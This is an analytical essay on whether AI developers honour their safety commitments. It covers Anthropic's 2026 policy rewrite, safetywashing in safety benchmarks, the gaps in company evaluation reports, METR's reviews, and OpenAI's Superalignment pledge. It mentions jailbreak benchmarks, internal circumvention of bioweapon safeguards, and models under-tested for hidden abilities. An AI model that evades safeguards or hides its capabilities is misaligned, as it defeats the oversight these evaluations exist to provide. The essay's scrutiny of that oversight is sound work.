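Anthropic replaced the commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals, and the company publicly grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method for getting past its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was a meaningful one, since Anthropic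 had said when setting it that it was only moderately confident of success, but a company that picks its own targets can avoid the ones it expects to miss.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It must acknowledge in them when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models pose as much. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because others are creating the danger anyway, its board and its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

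The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, where a "highly capable" model means roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
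| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it at least matches their protection |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation it says it fears. They also don't require a delay when the evidence about rivals is unclear, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

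After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most recent version as of mid-November, the company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. That may be sincere, but Anthropic could keep this commitment by strongly considering a pause and deciding against it.

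### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to work on safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

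The company had also hoped that its thresholds would persuade others to act. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would introduce safeguards and show governments the evidence. But it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety proposals had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

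Some of the higher requirements might also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mostly call for something close to SL4, one level lower, so the report does not show that Anthropic would have been unable to meet those recommendations.

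A further reason for the removal is that the old policy gave the people assessing models an incentive not to declare that one had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Kunda's research suggests how they could avoid declaring it without lying, because an ambiguous test result leaves room for a plausible case that the model has not quite crossed. Removing the commitment reduces this incentive, but Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and let people outside the company decide whether a model had crossed. Anthropic replied in the new policy that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for such outside review, although it planned to experiment with it.

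### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. When the new version came out, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He thought the old policy had become harmful in some respects and that the new one would reduce risk more.

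He thought the old RSP had partly succeeded. He believed it had got many teams with other priorities to do the work needed to make Claude hard to trick into helping with weapons, though he was unsure whether the goal had been worth so much effort. He thought this had worked because the goal was achievable. The requirements for ASL-4 and above seemed to him out of reach in the time available unless the company paused, perhaps for years. Staff could either attempt long shots that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

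Karnofsky left open the possibility that Anthropic might pause alone in some future situation, but he thought he could not describe the right circumstances well enough in advance to bind the company to a pause. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

His account differs from the official one in one respect. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that a collective action problem drove the change. Karnofsky wrote that his main reason was to correct design flaws, and that he did not see the race as a coordination problem at all. In a coordination problem, all the developers would prefer to slow down together but none dares to go first. Karnofsky thought that some companies near the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. Both views are reasons not to pause alone. But if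 Karnofsky is right, promises in the appendix that depend on competitors being careful will seldom apply, and he described them as more a signal of intentions than a solution. The difference does not show that either reason was a pretext, since colleagues often support a decision for different reasons.

Some commenters also pointed to Karnofsky's financial interest. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so he had much to lose from a long pause. This interest is a good reason to check his account against what he wrote before he joined the company.

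### What people understood the policy to promise

One long-standing critic of Anthropic reported asking employees about the company's rumoured promise not to advance the frontier. More than a dozen times, he said, they told him that the RSP bound the company. They said the rumoured promise had been vague at most, whereas the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Another commenter wrote that many people had relied on the commitment, including when making career decisions.

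Karnofsky replied that he was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of who had promised what. He could not recall encountering such promises. But he accepted that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Anthropic's own documents are stronger evidence for the critic than most people's recollections would be. In the change log for version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it wrote that the earlier policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That describes an unconditional promise, even though version 2.0 had contained the footnote about competitors. Since Anthropic left out this exception when it later summarised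 the policy, it is understandable that outsiders overlooked it too.

In 2023, an Anthropic researcher defended the RSP by arguing that it stated clearly when the company would pause. He later said that he still thought so, but that he had not claimed Anthropic would never change the text. This is a fair reading of his words, but it means Anthropic had committed to little, since the company could rewrite the conditions whenever they became inconvenient.

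### The cost-change test, in both directions

The first argument against sincerity is the timing. A public commitment is a signal that ties the sender's hands, so the sender gives up little until it has to keep the commitment. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower threshold for AI that does AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Karnofsky also reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Staff generally took those thresholds to require protection against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve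 without a pause.

So the commitment was close to requiring a large sacrifice when Anthropic removed it. A sincere company might have removed it at the same point, because people often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they prepare to apply it. To tell sincere reasoning from motivated justification, it would help to know whether Anthropic's people already held their reasons when the commitment required little sacrifice.

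METR's 2023 post introducing the idea of such policies suggested an escape clause in case reckless rivals kept going. In a 2024 report on if-then commitments, published before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky suggested that a company might stop following its commitments if someone who ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. The critic who remembered the employees' assurances accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but objected to what the others had told him.

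But METR's clause required a company using it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy before any such emergency. Karnofsky argued that the 2023 wording had assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models, and that the ambiguous test results had shown there was no such line. The exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy was much narrower than the one METR suggested, so Karnofsky's earlier writing is good evidence about his own sincerity but weaker evidence about Anthropic's intentions.

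The widened footnote of October 2024 is better evidence about the company. Anthropic wrote it 16 months before the rewrite, when the most demanding requirements were further off, and it already allowed for rivals without equivalent safeguards. The idea that restraint should depend on competitors therefore predates 2026. This explains why Williams and Freund, who disliked the removal at first, were less worried than some other critics, as they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

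Anthropic had changed the policy three times before 2026, so the defence that it was always open to revision is true. But this does little to show sincerity, because a company would want the power to revise its promise whether it meant to keep the promise or drop it. The defence is also hard to reconcile with employees telling outsiders that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change and explaining it at length. It had previously left people guessing about whether it would stay behind the frontier, but this time it named the commitment it was dropping and took the criticism. Williams and Freund thought this was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not have honoured, or staying within the exception by arguing that its own models added little to the danger. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for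 its safety goals.

The evidence makes it unlikely that the drafters invented their reasons to excuse the change, but it does less to rule out motivated reasoning. The objections to pausing alone were already available in 2023, yet Anthropic accepted public credit for a firm commitment then and acted on the objections only when the commitment threatened its business. An internal memo dated before the thresholds were close, describing the same flaws and proposing the same remedy, would be strong evidence in the company's favour.

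### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added its own exception to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of the RSP, in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The update, which also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed. It would then have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

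This exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in that a rival must actually have released the system. It also requires OpenAI to be more careful than that rival, which may not take much if the rival is reckless. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

Both companies therefore made their safeguards depend on what rivals do, and both had commercial reasons to want that freedom. OpenAI's clause kept the stricter requirement as the default and required the company to admit publicly when it departed from it. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite removed the default, so the company no longer has to announce that it is making an exception.

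### How the new policy worked in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.4 sets a threshold for this, which Anthropic meets if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally made training nine times more effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

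On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the filing with its earlier versions. In October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document published on 9 November had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's research as a whole rather than a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*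 (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about honesty, since Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast instead of waiting for proof. But this evidence is hard to interpret, because meeting the threshold no longer required a pause and the company also had to avoid misleading investors. Zinner adds that readers cannot judge the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

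Under the policy, Anthropic's plans at this point include ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive records of AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". The first promise in the appendix would require Anthropic to delay only if clear evidence showed that no competitor would soon have a similar model. Such evidence would be hard to find because OpenAI and Google are close behind.

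Version 3.0 defined the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which had been Anthropic's working definition of the higher AI research threshold before the rewrite. Anthropic has since refined the wording, so the old threshold might not have applied on exactly the same day. Still, within about nine months of removing the commitment, the company had probably reached the point where the old policy would have required it to meet the stronger security standard, pause, or openly use its exception.

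Anthropic had other reasons not to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI, and that it would not slow frontier development unilaterally. In November Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law that bound every developer would answer the objection to pausing alone, so anyone who sincerely holds that objection should support one.

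### Wording that would have settled the question

Much of the dispute arose because the main text of the RSP read like an unconditional promise, while the exception and the power to revise it made the promise conditional. Anthropic could have prevented this in 2023 with a few plain sentences. These two versions are invented:

- *Unconditional:* Anthropic will not train a model beyond this threshold without these safeguards, even if every competitor does. No change to this clause takes effect until a year after Anthropic announces it.
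- *Conditional:* Anthropic will pause at this threshold only while every developer within six months of it also pauses. An outside body named here will decide whether that is so, and Anthropic will announce within a week if it stops relying on this clause.

The notice period matters as much as the promise, because under version 3.0 Anthropic need only publish a change by the day it takes effect, and so can remove a commitment before anyone who relied on it has time to respond. Had a year's notice been required, Anthropic would have had to decide in February 2026 either to keep its commitment until February 2027, past the November threshold, or to break it visibly.

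## Safetywashing in benchmarks and safety reports

Since February 2026 Anthropic has offered regular Risk Reports in place of a commitment to pause, so outsiders need to know how much they can rely on these reports. AI companies also publish test scores as evidence that their models are safe. Both can involve safetywashing, which means presenting work or a company as safer, or more useful to safety, than it is.

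### From greenwashing to safetywashing

A 2022 forum post proposed the word "safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing". Its main example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post also acknowledged that greenwashing can do some good. For example, hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up care about the environment.

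Lizka Vaintrob, in *Beware safety-washing* (2023), listed several forms that it might take in an AI company:

- choosing whichever approach to safety is convenient
- using the word "safety" for other things the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias
- setting up a safety team and publicising it, but giving it little power
- promoting the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy

Vaintrob's concern was partly practical. People may work for a company or fund it because they misunderstand what it does, and a company that gets credit for a safety label has less reason to do safety work.

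One reader objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader thought the arguments about extinction were flimsy and that a team preventing more immediate harms was doing real safety work. Such a team could be accused of safetywashing merely for disagreeing with the accuser. Vaintrob accepted that the word could become a bludgeon, but doubted that people know the right answers on climate or food either.

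The objection is strong against rating a whole company but weaker against narrower accusations, because people who disagree about what safety requires can still agree on whether a test result supports the claim a company bases on it.

### Testing the safety tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as the result of safety work.

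The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that its results had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. The capability score of model *i* is

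capability*ᵢ* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

where *z*ᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Next, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when the rankings match and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

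ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The five models below are invented. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get round a model's safeguards.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −2.0 | 35 | 60 |
| B | −0.9 | 44 | 81 |
| C | 0.1 | 58 | 42 |
| D | 0.8 | 52 | 73 |
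| E | 2.0 | 67 | 55 |

For truthfulness, only C and D are out of order, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. This test ranks the models almost exactly as a general exam would. For jailbreaks, Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is −30%, so that test's ranking doesn't closely match the exam's.

The real results varied just as much. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low.

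| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
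| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. Many correlated just as closely with the computing power used in training.

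Small choices in a test's design could determine how closely its scores tracked accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One measure of this, RMS calibration error, correlated only weakly with accuracy (20.1%), while another, the Brier score, correlated almost perfectly (95.5%). The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores consist only of the second term, which is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Since a lower Brier score is better, a reader who took it as a measure of calibration would wrongly conclude that the more accurate model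 was better calibrated.

BBQ, a test of bias, asks ambiguous questions, which the accompanying text doesn't answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. It also asks unambiguous questions, which the text does answer. More capable models did better on the unambiguous questions (a correlation of 76.8%) but not on the ambiguous ones (−37.3%). BBQ's creators included the unambiguous questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind used them as a safety measure.

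### What a high correlation shows

A benchmark can be useful even if scores on it rise with capability. A more capable model may repeat fewer falsehoods, for example, which helps everyone who relies on it. But a developer that has only made its model more capable has not earned credit for a separate safety effort.

A straight line fitted to the invented models' truthfulness scores predicts about 74 for a model with a capability score of 3.0. If a company releases such a model and it scores 75, the company can truthfully advertise an 8-point improvement on model E, but only 1 of those points is more than general ability would predict. The line predicts about 52 for a much weaker model with a capability score of 0.1. If that model scored 70, its developer would have a better claim to have improved truthfulness in particular.

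A high correlation could also arise from real safety work. The companies that spend the most on computing may also spend the most on safety training, so both scores would rise together. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis with base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, so safety training cannot explain most of it. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a test scored at random would also have one.

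The more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A company that reports only the tests on which scores improve with capability leaves out these risks.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues suggest that people class work as safety research because a safety team did it, that companies want to look responsible, and that researchers describe their projects in ways that appeal to grant-makers. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* adds that exaggerated claims about a model may be honest mistakes, because performance is hard to measure. Its example is Google's PaLM, which came to be seen as worse for most purposes than an earlier OpenAI model, though its press release suggested otherwise.

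The 2024 figures are dated because they describe models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Later work has shown that safety scores can improve separately from capability. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and found fixes for all ten that did not reduce the models' capabilities. This is the sort of progress that Ren and colleagues wanted developers to demonstrate before claiming credit. However, Claude was trying to raise those particular scores, so the models may have improved less in other situations. Anthropic itself called the success of alignment research enormously challenging to measure.

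### Whether company reports support their conclusions

Before releasing a model, companies test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies, examined the results they published. He mainly complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained why their results showed that a model was safe.

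OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model, which did well on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 had not already reached that point. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results to human performance. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe.

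Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models. A developer that withholds useful tools from a model, or doesn't notice it giving up early, will measure less capability than a determined user could get from it. On one set of research tasks, a version of Claude scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests after scoring 0.51 in METR's, though Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests had not shown that its model wasn't dangerous, although this turned out to be true.

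A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at each task in its test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score with several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

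A company may have good reason to keep parts of a biological test secret, but that does not explain why it would leave out what result would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman thought this should be easy to provide. Some later reports explain more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and lists that argument's limitations, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

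### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports with access to unpublished material. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

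The August report raised a different problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "about 2" would have been more informative than "below 2".

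A measurement of 1.97 is hardly different from 2, but a doubling was also the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company said on 10 November that it had met that threshold. Five days earlier, in its review of the August report, METR had agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further and concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

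METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation that included about 15 interviews and the test scores of unreleased models. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmark data gave a factor of 1.9 in the main analysis and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

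With that much uncertainty, Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it left out the company's own doubt. The omission could have come from ordinary editing, or from motivated reasoning, since someone who would prefer the answer to be below 2 could easily regard the extra sentence as unnecessary. Deliberate concealment is harder to believe, because Anthropic gave METR the private version, and that wording became public even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

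Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where the redactions affected its findings, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgment much more than was ideal.

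Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. A company would want to keep such details secret whether it was worried about a race or only wanted to protect its lead, so the redactions are almost no evidence of which motive Anthropic had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

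Anthropic has also volunteered unwelcome facts. Its August report disclosed that its filters for bioweapons material had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but now thought better of them, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He made this conditional on the company not silently omitting the worst of it, and outsiders cannot check that.

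### Scoring promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to break its models' safeguards. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

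| Company | Indicators met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Their average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies had not generally promised to publish such evidence, and describing security measures in detail can weaken them. A high score can be misleading too. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Every company got credit for reporting what its models could do, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. The researchers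 also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it.

One indicator is similar to an item on Vaintrob's list. To get credit for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection did, although OpenAI had the highest total score.

### What an outsider can check

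Several useful checks require no opinion about anyone's sincerity:

- **Rerun the tests.** Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a public benchmark, and can compare its safety score with those of equally capable models.
- **Read consecutive reports together.** Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic had called one biology test too easy to rule out danger when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7. In its report on Claude 4, it said only that its models were below that test's threshold, without mentioning the earlier judgment.
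- **Look up the reviewer's terms.** *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit conflicts of interest and the reviewers' level of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, that it made no redactions, and that they had worked only from its internal report.
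- **Note which way the errors point.** Anthropic's miscounted survey response and its omitted doubt about the factor of 2 both made its case look stronger. Two random errors would both do so a quarter of the time, and reviewers look harder for flattering errors than for unflattering ones, so this is only a weak sign of bias. Ten such errors in a row would be much stronger evidence.

These checks work least well for models a company has not released. In its November assessment, METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and what staff told it.

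## Employees who resigned, were dismissed or spoke out

METR interviewed Anthropic's staff with the company's consent. When employees resign in protest or criticise their employer, outsiders can learn similar things without the company deciding what to share. In 2024 several of OpenAI's safety researchers left, some after a dispute over computing power the company had promised for their work.

### The Superalignment pledge

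OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead research into how to make AI systems follow human intentions when those systems are much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it had no solution to this problem, that such systems could cause human extinction, and that it wanted to solve the core technical challenges within four years. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

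Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra chips in between, but executives routinely turned down this team's requests. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

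How far this fell short depends on what the pledge meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and twice as much a year later. The team would get 20 units in its first year under the first reading and 5 under the second. Five units is 2.5% of the doubled supply, so a team with 1% or 2% of that supply would have received less than either of those readings promised.

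OpenAI's research plan gives some support to the third reading, which could excuse the company. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work, so most of the demand would have come late. It had also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, so disbanding the team did not automatically break the promise. But a company that intended to spend so much would have needed a figure for its budgets, and the researchers meant to use the computing power never learned of one. Without a figure, an executive could refuse each request while sincerely believing there was plenty of time left to keep the pledge.

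### Why Leike left

Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research.

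Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who then returned. Another said it had existed from the start. This disagreement suggests that the sources had not agreed on a story, although people from one disappointed team may still share a grievance. OpenAI's other teams probably wanted more chips too, which would make the refusals less sinister but would not address Leike's complaint about which work came first.

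The forum post *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* reproduces the exchange, in which Altman conceded that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described a different approach to safety, which relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. They may have sincerely believed that Leike's research was a worse use of chips. If so, OpenAI could have said that it no longer planned to devote a fifth of its chips to that research.

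Fortune (2024) reported that Leike then joined Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. A job at a rival gives a critic a reason to speak badly of his old employer, but Leike's criticisms were specific enough for others to confirm. His choice of employer also suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was building frontier AI rather than to building it at all.

### Exit agreements that made silence uninformative

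When Sutskever left OpenAI, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may well have believed this, but OpenAI's exit agreements at the time made it hard to tell whether departing employees' praise was sincere.

Willison quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement. It prohibited former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the prohibition existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

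Suppose, for illustration, that people without serious safety concerns never criticise the company after leaving, and that half of those with concerns would do so if they could speak freely. A worried leaver is then half as likely to stay silent as an unworried one, so a reader who starts at even odds should put the chance that a silent leaver was worried at one in three. If the threat to their equity silences 95% of worried leavers, the reader's estimate falls only from 50% to 49%.

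Because the agreement was secret, outsiders did not know which of these calculations applied. Before May 2024 they could reasonably have found the quiet departures mildly reassuring, even though these gave them almost no information.

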